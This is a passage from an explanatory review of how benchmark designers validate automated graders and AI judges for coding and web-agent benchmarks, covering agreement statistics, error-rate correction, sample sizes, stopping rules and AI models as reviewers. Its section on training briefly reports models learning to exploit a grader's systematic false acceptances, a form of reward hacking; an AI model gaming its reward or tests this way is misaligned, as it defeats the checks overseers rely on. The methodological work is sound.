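
*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that agreement coefficients measure the wrong thing when the purpose is to choose a judge. If the correct answers are known, there is no need to correct for chance, and what matters is how well the judge handles each kind of item. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct items it passes and the share of wrong items it fails, or

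balanced accuracy = 1 − (false rejection rate + false acceptance rate) / 2.

In the table it stays at 92% for the accurate grader and drops to 65% for the poor one, as a designer would want. The argument assumes that the human labels are right, so the measure suits comparing a grader with carefully settled human labels. It doesn't suit comparing two reviewers, because neither person's verdicts can serve as the correct answers, and kappa remains a reasonable choice there.

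The two error rates are the most useful figures for a grader because they show which kind of mistake to fix. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) similarly notes that a single summary coefficient cannot answer every question about reliability, and that researchers can calculate agreement separately for each category. The best practice is to publish the full table of counts, as Nukrai and colleagues did, so that readers can calculate every measure in this section.

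### How the choice of sample changes the figures

A random sample of submissions may contain few that the grader failed, so designers often take equal numbers of passes and failures. This gives them more failures to examine, but the sample no longer has the same proportion of failures as the benchmark.

*TeleGen* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that uses runtime logs to repair AI-written web applications. A browser agent judged 493 of 647 tasks successful and the other 154 unsuccessful. To check these verdicts, one person reviewed 30 successes and 30 failures, each from a different project, without seeing the agent's verdicts. The reviewer agreed with 28 of the success verdicts and 26 of the failure verdicts, for a total of 54 out of 60 (90.0%, kappa 0.80).

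Failures make up half of this sample but only 24% of all the tasks. Luo and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each group by its true share:

(493 / 647) × 93.3% + (154 / 647) × 86.7% = 91.7%.

Each success in the sample represents about 16 tasks in the full set, and each failure about 5. Applying these weights to the published counts gives the second column below. Agreement hardly changes, because the agent was about equally reliable on both groups, but the error rates change far more.

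| | Sample of 60 | Reweighted to 647 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| False rejection rate | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| False acceptance rate | 7.1% | 19.8% |

The sample was balanced by the agent's verdict, so it shows directly how often a "success" is really a success. Estimating what share of the wrong applications the agent accepts requires reweighting the sample to the original mix of verdicts. Reweighting raises this false acceptance rate from 7.1% to 19.8% and reverses the apparent finding that the agent is more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work. The 19.8% is a rough estimate because it rests on only two wrongly accepted tasks, but the unweighted 7.1% is wrong even as a rough estimate.

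The reweighted counts also suggest that a person would have judged about 74% of the tasks successful, compared with 76% for the agent. The overall score is therefore nearly right, even though the agent may mark a fifth of the failed tasks as successful.

### Items, mean scores and rankings

Agreement with reviewers can be measured on individual items, on mean scores and on the ranking of models, and a grader can do well on one of these while doing badly on another.

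#### Mean scores

On EvoWeb's functional tests, the engineers' mean score was 0.775 and the grader's was 0.770. The engineers and the grader still disagreed on 13 of the 100 runs, but the disagreements went in both directions and almost cancelled out.

On the integration tests, the disagreements did not cancel out. The engineers and the grader agreed on 88% of items, slightly more than on the new-feature tests, but the engineers' mean score was 0.720 and the grader's was 0.770. This bias of +0.050 has a confidence interval of +0.009 to +0.091, so the grader was probably lenient on these tests. In this sample, the engineers' mean was lower for integration than for new features, while the grader's was the same for both. One of EvoWeb's main conclusions is that models struggle most with integration, and this leniency suggests that the benchmark understates the problem.

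An automatic grader and human reviewers can give similar scores on average but disagree on individual outputs. Mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between their scores on each output, measures this disagreement. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work, compared an AI judge with people on 48 outputs. For text outputs, the judge's mean was 0.504 and the people's was 0.476, a difference of 0.028, but the mean absolute error was 0.134. For visual outputs, the judge's mean was 0.492 and the people's was 0.666, with a mean absolute error of 0.303. The judge's ranking of the visual outputs had a slight negative correlation with the human ranking (−0.259), although this could be chance with only 24 outputs.

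#### From items to scores

A few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in a benchmark's score, depending on how the benchmark combines them. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tests agents that follow written instructions for specialised work, and an AI judge grades each task against a list of criteria. The judge disagreed with a human on only 3.61% of 941 decisions. But the benchmark's strict scoring counts a task only if it meets every criterion, so one wrong verdict can change the whole task's result. For the criteria about how the agent worked, the strict score was 26% using the judge's verdicts and 20% using the human's.

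EvoWeb's main score, Grade, also depends on where errors occur. It assumes that users give up when a request turns out worse than they will tolerate, and averages the results over all levels of tolerance. Suppose an application scores 1 on nine of its ten requests and 0.5 on the other. Its mean accuracy is 0.95 whichever request scored 0.5. Its Grade is 0.95 if that was the last request but 0.50 if it was the first, because many users would have left before seeing the rest. A grader's mistake on the first request therefore changes Grade ten times as much as the same mistake on the last.

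#### Rankings

Researchers usually compare rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. If *n* models have no ties and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The developers of the language model GLM-5 tested how well an AI agent that grades web interfaces agreed with human experts, both on individual checklist items and on model rankings. The agent and the experts agreed on 94% of 130 items, and most disagreements concerned visual quality. Their separate rankings of eight models had a Spearman correlation of 0.857. At least one model's rank must therefore have differed by two or more places, because this correlation means the squared rank differences add up to 12, and they could add up to at most 8 if no rank differed by more than one place. A grader can thus agree with people on almost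 every item and still misplace models whose true scores are close.

In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research skills, two AI judges, Qwen and DeepSeek, agreed on 92.76% of 9,874 checklist verdicts, with a kappa of 0.717. Qwen was clearly more lenient, passing items that DeepSeek failed in 648 of their 715 disagreements. The two judges still ranked the models almost identically on a subset of 20 tasks (ρ = 0.964). If a judge is equally lenient towards every model, all the scores rise and the order stays much the same.

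Changing the judge in *SkillForgeBench* had a larger effect on the scores but didn't change the order of the models. For finished work by agents that had the instructions, the strict scores of three models fell from 52% to 30%, from 42% to 28% and from 20% to 8%. EvoWeb's average Grade across eight models was 0.579 with the standard judge and 0.457 with the harshest of three alternatives. No alternative reversed the order of more than 3 of the 28 pairs of models, and all the reversals involved three models whose Grades were within 0.015 of one another.

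These comparisons between AI judges show that the rankings are stable, but not that people would rank the models the same way. Models that differ widely in ability are also fairly easy to rank. In *DV-World* (2026), a data visualisation benchmark, human annotators ranked the models identically even though they did not fully agree on individual items (weighted kappa 0.903). The benchmark reports agreement separately for items, whole cases and model rankings, so readers can choose the figure they need.

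Someone choosing between two models may need only the ranking to be right. A company that requires safeguards above a certain score needs an accurate mean. The refinement loop depends on accurate grades for individual items, because designers repair individual tests.

### Repeatability and correctness

A grader is repeatable if it always gives the same submission the same verdict. A repeatable grader can still be wrong every time, as with the pylint test that imports `get_annotation`.

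*SWE Atlas* uses Opus 4.5 as its judge. Across five repeat runs, the judge's average pairwise kappa was 0.983, but its kappa with the human gradings was 0.88. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had kappas of 0.84 and 0.78 with the human gradings.

The two figures for Opus 4.5 come from different samples, since the human comparison included test writing and refactoring as well as questions about code. The gap of about 0.10 is therefore only a rough measure of the judge's consistent errors. It still suggests that most of the disagreement with people would remain if the judge graded everything again, in which case a majority vote over several runs would do little to improve its accuracy.

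In *SkillForgeBench*, by contrast, two runs of the judge disagreed with each other on 3.29% of decisions and with the human on 3.61% and 3.40%. Since the runs disagreed with each other about as often as with the human, some of the disagreement with the human is likely random, and combining several runs might remove part of it.

Poor repeatability also limits how accurate a judge can be. If two runs differ on 3.29% of decisions, at least one run must be wrong on each of those decisions, so their average error rate must be at least half of 3.29%, or about 1.6%.

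## How much agreement is enough

The refinement loop ends when agreement meets a target, but some designers never state the target as a number. Zhou and colleagues stopped revising OmegaUse-OfficeVal when its scores were "sufficiently aligned" with those of experts. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) had reviewers repeat their scoring "until high agreement is reached". Designers who set a number usually take it from a standard scale for kappa, choose a round percentage, or use the rate at which reviewers agree with one another. A better method is to base the target on how much error is acceptable for the intended decision, although this takes more human labels.

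### Labels for kappa

The best-known scale comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and used them to keep the wording consistent in one worked example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the patients in Winnipeg and 48% of those in New Orleans, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30.

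Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, set stricter cut-offs for alpha, his own chance-corrected coefficient. He advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80.

These scales are familiar to readers, and a designer who adopts one before the first round cannot quietly lower the threshold later. Chrome for Developers asks its experts to reach 0.61, the start of the "substantial" range. But kappa depends on the mix of submissions as well as on the grader. The grader described earlier, with 8% errors of each kind, would be rated "almost perfect" on a sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong submissions but only "moderate" on one where 94% are correct. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* makes the more basic objection that what counts as good agreement depends on how people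 will use the assessment, which no general scale can take into account.

A designer can also reach a cut-off without improving anything. Krippendorff warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that agreement becomes deceptively high if coders discuss the instructions among themselves or settle doubts by consensus. Kappa should therefore be calculated from the verdicts reviewers gave before any discussion.

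### A fixed percentage

A target such as 90% exact agreement is easier to explain, and anyone can check it by counting. But it lets poor graders through, like the one described earlier that agreed with reviewers on 92% of submissions but passed two thirds of the wrong ones. For the same reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accepts percentage agreement for describing a grader but not for deciding whether to use it.

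The percentage of agreement also depends on how many items in the sample are easy to judge. EvoWeb's browser agent matched the engineers on 95.0% of the clear runs and 38.5% of the unclear ones, so a designer could pass or miss a 90% target just by changing the proportion of clear runs.

### The human ceiling

A target based on how often reviewers agree with one another adjusts to the difficulty of the task. If experienced programmers agree on only 80% of submissions, it seems unreasonable to demand 95% agreement from a grader. METR similarly adjusted for human performance by dividing the models' merge rates by 68%, the share of human patches that maintainers had accepted.

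If a grader only has to agree with reviewers as often as they agree with each other, careless or confused reviewers set a low bar. Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 20% of submissions, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A grader that also misjudges 20%, independently of the reviewers, would agree with each of them 68% of the time and so meet the bar. A perfect grader would agree with each reviewer 80% of the time, more often than the reviewers agree with each other.

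The difference can be large. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses ratings of second-language speech from 80 people, whose average contains almost no random error. One trained rater's scores correlate with that average at only 0.57 to 0.62. A scoring program that reaches 0.62 is as good as one rater, but still far from matching the group's average.

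A grader can agree with the reviewers' consensus more than a single reviewer does simply because the two are measured against different numbers of people. *NegT2IBench* (2026), an image generation benchmark, compares its automatic evaluators with the majority of three annotators, but compares each annotator with only the other two. Two people make a noisier standard than three, so an evaluator can score higher than the annotators without being more reliable than a human, as the paper acknowledges.

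*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), also about images, makes the bolder claim that replacing its AI judge with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable. It bases this on the judge's kappa of 0.729 with the consensus of four annotators, which was higher than the kappa between any two annotators. The judge's kappas with the individual annotators are a fairer comparison. They range from 0.53 to 0.58, against an average of 0.53 between annotators, so the judge is about as good as one annotator, and these annotators agreed only moderately.

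#### Three kinds of agreement in Trace2Eval

*Trace2Eval* tests coding agents on 129 tasks reconstructed from real users' requests. An AI judge grades the finished work from 0 to 2 on 11 dimensions, such as whether the code runs and how robust it is. To check the judge, two developers independently graded 56 pieces of work on the same dimensions, giving 616 grades each. A third developer then read their grades and reasons, inspected the work and set a final reference grade. Shi, Jie and colleagues report kappa for each comparison and weight the dimensions by their importance to users.

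| Dimension | Two reviewers | Agent and reviewers | Reviewers and reference | Agent and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11, weighted | 0.341 | 0.144 | 0.542 | 0.173 |
| Code execution | 0.622 | 0.283 | 0.762 | 0.287 |
| Architecture | 0.317 | 0.306 | 0.397 | 0.387 |
| Robustness | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.452 | 0.000 |
| Feature richness | 0.289 | 0.113 | 0.123 | 0.135 |

The comparison with the reference favours the reviewers, because the third developer had seen their grades but not the agent's. Comparing the agent directly with the reviewers avoids this advantage, but the agent's kappa with them (0.144) is still less than half their kappa with each other (0.341).

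Shi, Jie and colleagues still conclude that the agent can partly replace human graders. They point out that it matched the reference on 93.0% of decisions about whether work was usable (a grade above 0), compared with 92.9% for the reviewers. Deciding whether work is usable is much easier than choosing among three grades, and if nearly all the work was usable, an agent that never gave a 0 would match the reference about as often.

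They also note that the agent did slightly better than the reviewers on feature richness, with a kappa of 0.135 compared with 0.123. The reviewers' kappa was so low partly because they graded this dimension 0.70 points below the reference on average. On robustness, the agent's grades were always within one point of the reference, but so are the grades of anyone who always answers 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. The agent's kappa there was 0.000, the value for a grader that gives everything the same grade.

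The agent came closest to the reviewers on architecture, where they did not agree very well with each other, and fell far behind them on code execution, where they agreed best. Reviewers' agreement is more useful as a test of the labels, because it shows whether the labels are reliable enough to measure a grader.

### The error that the decision can bear

The remaining approach starts with what people will do with the scores. The opening section gave the observed pass rate as *s* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*, where *p* is the true pass rate, *r* the false rejection rate and *a* the false acceptance rate. Solving for *p* gives the corrected estimate:

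*p* = (*s* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for AI judges. Rogan and Gladen first used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

If *r* and *a* are both 0.1, true pass rates of 60% and 70% appear as 58% and 66%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. The correction recovers both true rates, since (0.58 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.6 and (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.7. In general, scores are too high when the true rate is below *a*/(*a* + *r*) and too low when it is above.

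The size of the distortion is *a*(1 − *p*) − *rp*, which cannot exceed the larger of the two error rates. A designer who can accept scores wrong by up to 5 points therefore needs both *r* and *a* to be at most 5%.

Published audits often report the share of passing submissions that are wrong. This figure can't be used as *a* in these formulas, because *a* is the share of wrong submissions that pass. For example, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study in which 68 of 877 patches (7.8%) that had passed SWE-bench Verified failed a broader set of the developers' tests. If a model scored 66%, with 7.8% of its passes wrong and no false rejections, its true pass rate would be 61% and *a* would be 13%.

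#### When the errors differ between models

The correction above requires the designer to know the error rates for the model being scored. If *r* differs between models, the scores can put them in the wrong order, even if *a* is the same for both, say 0.1.

| | True pass rate | False rejection rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 15% | 62.5% |
| Model B | 66% | 5% | 66.1% |

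Model A is 4 points better than model B but appears 3.6 points worse. Even a false rejection rate of 10% for model A would be enough to make it score below model B. Model B could easily have such an advantage if it saw the original fixes in training.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which an AI judge reversed the ranking of two models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. On biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's: 1 − *a* − *r* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 means that the verdicts carry no information.

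Correcting both scores with a single shared set of error rates made the result worse, making Gemma appear 33.0 points behind. The same formula with separate rates for each model gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was better. Another method that used labels for each model put Gemma about 15 points ahead. Most hidden tests are probably more accurate than these judges, but their error rates may also differ between models. Lee and colleagues' correction can be reused for a new model only if the grader's errors depend solely on whether the answer is correct. Fiedler recommends checking this by publishing the error rates for each model, and making a weaker claim if they differ.

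In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, the judge graded slightly lower than the average annotator, but by a similar amount in all eight of the study's groups. This bias should therefore largely cancel out when the groups are compared.

A designer can also calculate the largest lead that grading errors could produce, however much the error rates differ between models. Suppose the false rejection and false acceptance rates are both at most 5% for every model. In the worst case, the grader makes only false rejections for one model and only false acceptances for another. If both models have the same true pass rate *p*, the first loses at most 0.05*p* and the second gains at most 0.05(1 − *p*), which add up to 5 points. An observed lead of more than 5 points therefore cannot come from grading errors alone.

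#### Close comparisons

By the same reasoning, a lead of 1 point requires error rates of no more than 1%, so close comparisons need a much stricter limit. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows how an overall agreement figure can hide this. Its AI agent explores web applications, and AI judges score them on appearance, usability and fit to the user's request. The researchers compared these scores with human votes on 197 pairs of applications. Six annotators had reviewed the votes and corrected any errors, and two more had checked a fifth of the votes.

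The scores favoured the same application as the human vote in 168 pairs, or 85.3%. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Gap between the two scores (standardised) | Pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 or more | 132 | 90.9% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

A benchmark with a target of 85% agreement would pass overall, even though it chooses the wrong application in about a quarter of the closest pairs. There are only 65 such pairs, so the true agreement on them could be anywhere from about 62% to 83%. A designer who expects close contests should set the target for those pairs alone. Users can tell when a comparison is too close to be reliable, because the gap between two applications comes from the benchmark's own scores.

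These figures are for individual applications. Averages over many tasks are more stable. WebCraftBench's ranking of 17 models correlates at 0.890 with Code Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes. But averaging reduces only random errors, not errors that consistently favour one model.

Even without grader errors, a benchmark may have too few tasks to rank the top models reliably. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) places 13 models in the leading tier of SWE-bench Verified because their scores are too close to separate. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), which calculates how many verdicts could be wrong without overturning a claim about two models, could not establish a difference between any two of the six highest scorers it examined there. Grader errors add to the uncertainty. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites an audit in which removing tasks with quality problems raised the mean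 score by 9.9% and changed the rankings.

#### Separate limits for the two errors

Some uses are far more sensitive to one type of error than the other. Liu and colleagues, who built ReviveBench, note that false rejections deny a model credit, whereas false acceptances limit how much it can achieve by retrying until an attempt passes. If *a* = 0.1 and errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten wrong attempts will pass. A team that uses tests to choose among many attempts needs a very low *a*, but may accept a higher *r*.

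Training can tolerate more grading error if the error is random. Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their programs pass tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites experiments in which flipping up to 15% of the verdicts at random did little damage. But in other experiments it cites, on arithmetic, systematic false acceptances could make training collapse, probably because a model can learn to exploit a mistake the grader always makes. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a grader that recognised most correct programs still gave poor rewards when too many of the programs it passed were wrong, although this result comes from one training run per grader.

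### How many submissions to check

A small sample can make a poor grader look perfect. If a grader makes no errors in 50 checks, its error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, because a grader with that error rate has a 5% chance of getting all 50 right. The table gives the number of checks needed to show that an error rate is below a limit.

| Limit | Checks with no errors | Checks with one error |
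|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The two error rates need separate samples because false rejections occur only among correct submissions and false acceptances only among wrong ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a hypothetical set of 1,000 items that includes 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a single miss would change the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Oversampling the rare items solves this, as long as the designer reweights the results.

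Submissions to the same task are not independent checks. An overly strict test may reject five correct submissions for the same reason, and reviewing five submissions to a task with sound tests reveals little more than reviewing one. *SWE-Duel* (2026), in which coding agents plant and repair bugs, audited 50 failed repairs and found three false rejections (6.0%, with an interval from 2.1% to 16.2%). All three came from two tasks, so the interval should probably be wider.

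For *n* submissions with *m* per task, the effective sample size is roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the grader's errors on the same task. With five submissions per task and ρ = 0.5, 200 submissions provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. Checking one submission from each of many tasks makes better use of the reviewers' time.

Correcting a score also needs more labels than a designer might expect. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected pass rate. If the true pass rate is 0.7, both error rates are 0.1, and reviewers have labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions, the uncertainty is about ±5.6 points, however many submissions the grader has scored. If reviewers instead judged 200 random submissions and the grader was ignored, the uncertainty would be ±6.4 points, which is hardly worse. Reducing the grader's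 errors is usually more worthwhile than correcting for them afterwards.

Errors in the human labels limit how accurately any sample can measure a grader's error rate. If 2.8% of the labels are wrong, as in the earlier example with two reviewers and a third to settle disputes, even a perfect grader will appear to be wrong on 2.8% of submissions. A benchmark's maintainers therefore cannot use those labels to show that a grader's error rate is below 1%.

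### A stopping rule

A designer can write down the rule before the first round. The numbers below suit a benchmark that grades each task pass or fail and is meant to distinguish models more than 5 points apart.

1. **Claim.** Call one model better than another only if its lead is more than 5 points and also exceeds the uncertainty from the limited number of tasks. Both *r* and *a* must therefore be below 5% for each model.
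2. **Labels.** Two reviewers judge every submission without seeing the grader's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. If the first two agree on less than 90% of a trial batch, improve their instructions before revising the grader. At 90%, each reviewer errs on about 5% of submissions and the settled labels on less than 1%, provided the reviewers' errors are independent.
3. **Rounds.** Revise and regrade the working sample until a full round reveals no further fault in the tests, task descriptions, environment or grader code. Allow at most five rounds.
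4. **Final check.** For each model, take 93 correct and 93 wrong submissions from the held-out sample, with no more than one per task. Stop if the grader makes at most one error in each group.
5. **Failure.** If the grader fails, add those submissions to the working sample, revise once more and repeat the final check on new tasks. Allow only one repeat, since two attempts give a grader with a 5% error rate almost a 10% chance of passing by luck. If it fails again, publish the measured error rates and raise the minimum lead to the highest rate that the results allow.

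This rule will sometimes fail a good grader. A grader with a true error rate of 1% has about a 76% chance of passing the check on each group. A designer who finds that too low can use larger samples and allow more errors. A model that solves nearly every task may leave fewer than 93 wrong submissions to check, but false acceptances then matter less. At a true pass rate of 90%, even a false acceptance rate of *a* = 20% adds only 2 points to the measured pass rate, and the designer can add those 2 points to the minimum lead.

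## Using AI models as reviewers in the loop

The final check in that stopping rule needs 186 labelled submissions for every model, with at least two people judging each one. AI models can inspect far more tasks and failed attempts than engineers have time to read, so designers now give them part of the review.

### What models do and what people keep

Models already take part in most steps of the loop. In the projects described earlier, they flagged suspect tasks for Dan and colleagues, judged failed attempts in *E2E-SWE*, reran failing commands in *TestSuiteBench* and loosened strict tests for Aggarwal and Hu. OpenAI has also compared its investigator agents' findings with those of engineers.

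People usually decide what the benchmark should measure, set the final labels and approve the repairs. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes this division of work in a diagnostic test of 2,503 short questions for a language model the team was training. AI models helped divide the subject into separate capabilities, draft questions, look for borderline cases and write scoring programs. Researchers defined the limits of each capability, audited the material and approved what went into the test.

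Nine of the team's core contributors also rated, from 1 to 5, how independently AI agents could do 11 kinds of development work. After discussing the ratings, the team put running experiments and deploying models at level 4, where agents plan and revise their own work within goals that people set. Designing model architectures and learning algorithms was rated level 2, where people specify the procedure. The other seven tasks were rated level 3, where people approve the decisions that matter.

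These ratings are the opinions of people who built the workflow, and they measure independence rather than accuracy. Still, the same division makes sense for benchmark review, because rerunning a test is routine, while deciding whether a hidden requirement is fair takes judgment about what the benchmark is for.

### An expert and an AI agent improve the same grader

The most detailed comparison of human and AI work on a grader concerns web tasks, not code. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which decides whether an AI agent has completed a task in a web browser. The verifier uses a model to write a rubric from the task alone, find the screenshots most relevant to each requirement and score the agent's work. It then gives a separate verdict on whether the user got what they asked for. One typical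 run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

A human expert developed the verifier through 32 experiments over three weeks, comparing its verdicts with human labels on 140 runs. Cohen's kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7, and better rubrics accounted for roughly half the gain.

Like overly strict tests, the early rubrics required things the task hadn't asked for. One task asked for a concert listed on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the agent got 5 points out of 9 and failed. Without those three requirements, it got 5 out of 6 and passed. In early versions, the model also wrote the rubric and scored the agent in one step, and it tended to choose requirements that fitted what the agent had done. The expert separated the two steps.

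Rosset and colleagues then gave the job to an AI research agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. They removed the verifier's 2,000 lines of prompts but kept its 3,000 lines of code. The agent had to raise kappa without raising the false acceptance rate, and the system automatically undid any change that broke this rule. After about a day, kappa had levelled off near 0.55.

Most of the agent's edits adjusted a threshold or reworded the rubric to fix a specific failure. The expert made broader changes. After seeing the verifier fail many runs over trivial points, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses are free to audit, the expert wrote a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures.

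The agent started with both the code and the design principles that the expert had worked out, so it did not have to discover the most important ideas itself.

#### What "70% of expert quality" means

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the agent reached 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time. One day is about 5% of three weeks, but they give no formula for the 70%, and it doesn't match the kappas. Dividing the agent's 0.55 by the expert's peak of 0.7 gives 79%, and dividing it by the verifier's average of 0.64 over three runs gives 86%.

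In a second experiment, the agent started from the expert's best version and beat the expert's highest kappa. It kept four of the ten sets of changes it tried. The most useful one sent the rubric score to the step that gives the final verdict. If a run had earned at least 95% of the points, that step now had to name a specific critical problem before failing the run.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because identical prompts produced kappas from 0.64 to 0.71, and any person or machine that keeps the best of many noisy results is partly selecting for luck. At one point the agent undid a set of changes because kappa had fallen. It then reran its previous best version unchanged, got only 0.64, and concluded that the earlier score had been lucky. When it tried the rejected changes again, it kept them.

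#### Labels given before and after seeing the verdict

The reported kappa of 0.64 comes from the same 140 labels that guided the experiments, so it measures how well the verifier fits cases it was tuned on. A second AI agent checked that the first had not copied examples into the prompts, but a verifier can overfit without copied examples. On these 140 runs, the verifier accepted almost no failed runs but rejected about a third of the successful ones.

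The better evidence comes from 106 other runs. Two annotators hired through the company Browserbase judged each run before seeing the verifier's verdict, and again after reading the verdict and its reasons.

| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, verifier and people | 79% | 91% |
| Kappa, verifier and people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| False rejection rate | 62% | 35% |
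| False acceptance rate | 5% | 4% |
| Kappa between the two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Rosset and colleagues report that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. They base this on a kappa of 0.58, averaged over three runs of the verifier, using labels people gave after seeing its verdict. On the blind labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, well below the annotators' 0.57. Exact agreement was about 79% for both, but the verifier failed 62% of the runs that people had passed.

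The annotators changed 34 of their judgments on whether a task had succeeded, and 33 of the new judgments agreed with the verifier. Some of the changes were clearly corrections. In a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, one annotator had trusted the agent because it set the right filters, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the results, which is visible in the screenshot.

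Other changes may be due to anchoring, and the counts can't distinguish the two kinds of change. A third person judging the disputed runs from the screenshots alone would help. The model's reasons are best used as leads for people to check.

### Testing the reviewer on known cases

Designers can test an AI reviewer on cases with known answers. The cases must include sound work as well as faults, because a reviewer that marks everything as faulty would catch every planted fault and still be useless.

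Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested a model as the scorer in a study of AI code review. Several AI reviewers examined eight code files with planted defects and listed what they thought was wrong. The scorer, a separate model, then read the code and decided whether each reported defect was real.

Kwon first mixed 206 invented claims into the scorer's input, and the scorer rejected all of them. Many were easy to reject because they mentioned names that did not exist in the code. For a harder test, Kwon made 12 real claims false through small changes, such as moving a defect to another place, reversing a statement or altering a number. Kwon gave the scorer these claims along with 12 unaltered ones.

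The model reviewer rejected all 12 altered claims and kept 11 of the 12 real ones, giving no verdict on the last. This is a good result, but the test was very small. Six of the altered claims stated that the code was correct, so a model could have rejected them as defect reports without reading the file. The reviewer also missed none of the six more demanding claims, but with so few cases its true miss rate on them could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, compared with 22% for all 12.

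The real claims were also ones the scorer had accepted before. Accepting them again shows that it was consistent, but is weaker evidence that it was right the first time. All 24 claims came from only four files, and Kwon wrote the alterations knowing what the test was for.

The first version of this test was unusable because its format revealed the answers. Altered and real claims had different label prefixes and alternated in the list, so a model could have got full marks by following the pattern. Kwon rebuilt the test with neutral labels and put the claims in random order.

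#### Known cases for a code benchmark

A designer could apply this to hidden tests by pairing each faulty task with a repaired version. The reviewer should flag the faulty version and clear the repaired one. The pylint task that requires `get_annotation` would make a good pair, but OpenAI has published the fault, so a model may have memorized it. New faults planted by someone who did not build the reviewer make a fairer test. By the earlier calculation, the reviewer would have to flag 59 faulty tasks without a miss to show a miss rate below 5%, and clear 59 sound tasks without a false alarm to show an equally low false alarm rate.

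Reviewing each task once may not be enough. In Kwon's study, two sets of first-pass reviews used identical stored prompts, but one found the planted defect in 15 of 24 attempts and the other in 20 of 24. Kwon did not confirm that both sets used the same model version and settings, but given a gap this large, a single review with no warnings is weak evidence that a task is sound.

A reviewer can also look more accurate by discarding its doubtful findings. The share of its reports that are correct then rises, but any real faults among the discarded findings go unreported. Kwon therefore required the pipeline to audit the discarded findings before a run counted as complete. Benchmark designers can similarly have people inspect a random sample of the tasks that the reviewer cleared.

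### When models build the tasks as well

In *AutoCodeBench*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three DeepSeek models to make 3,920 programming problems in 20 languages. One model wrote test inputs and a solution based on real code. Running the solution gave the expected outputs, and the same model then wrote a matching problem description. A weaker model attempted each problem ten times, and problems it solved every time were discarded as too easy. The third model reviewed the rest, checking among other things whether the tests required anything the description did not mention.

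Six professional annotators then checked problems in six of the languages and judged 87.6% valid, so about one in eight was faulty even after the AI review. The true share of faulty problems may be higher, since the annotators could see the reviewing model's comments and may have relied on them. They did not check the other 14 languages, for which the models had mostly translated existing problems.

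The method could let faults through in two ways. A wrong solution produces wrong expected outputs, as in some later versions of HumanEval. The difficulty filter also keeps problems with impossible tests, because no model solves them, and this raises their share of the remaining problems.

The faults make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 solved 44.6% of the problems in the six languages. If it solved none of the invalid problems, it solved about 51% of the valid ones. That difference of about 6 points is larger than the 5-point lead in the stopping rule.

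### Errors that models share

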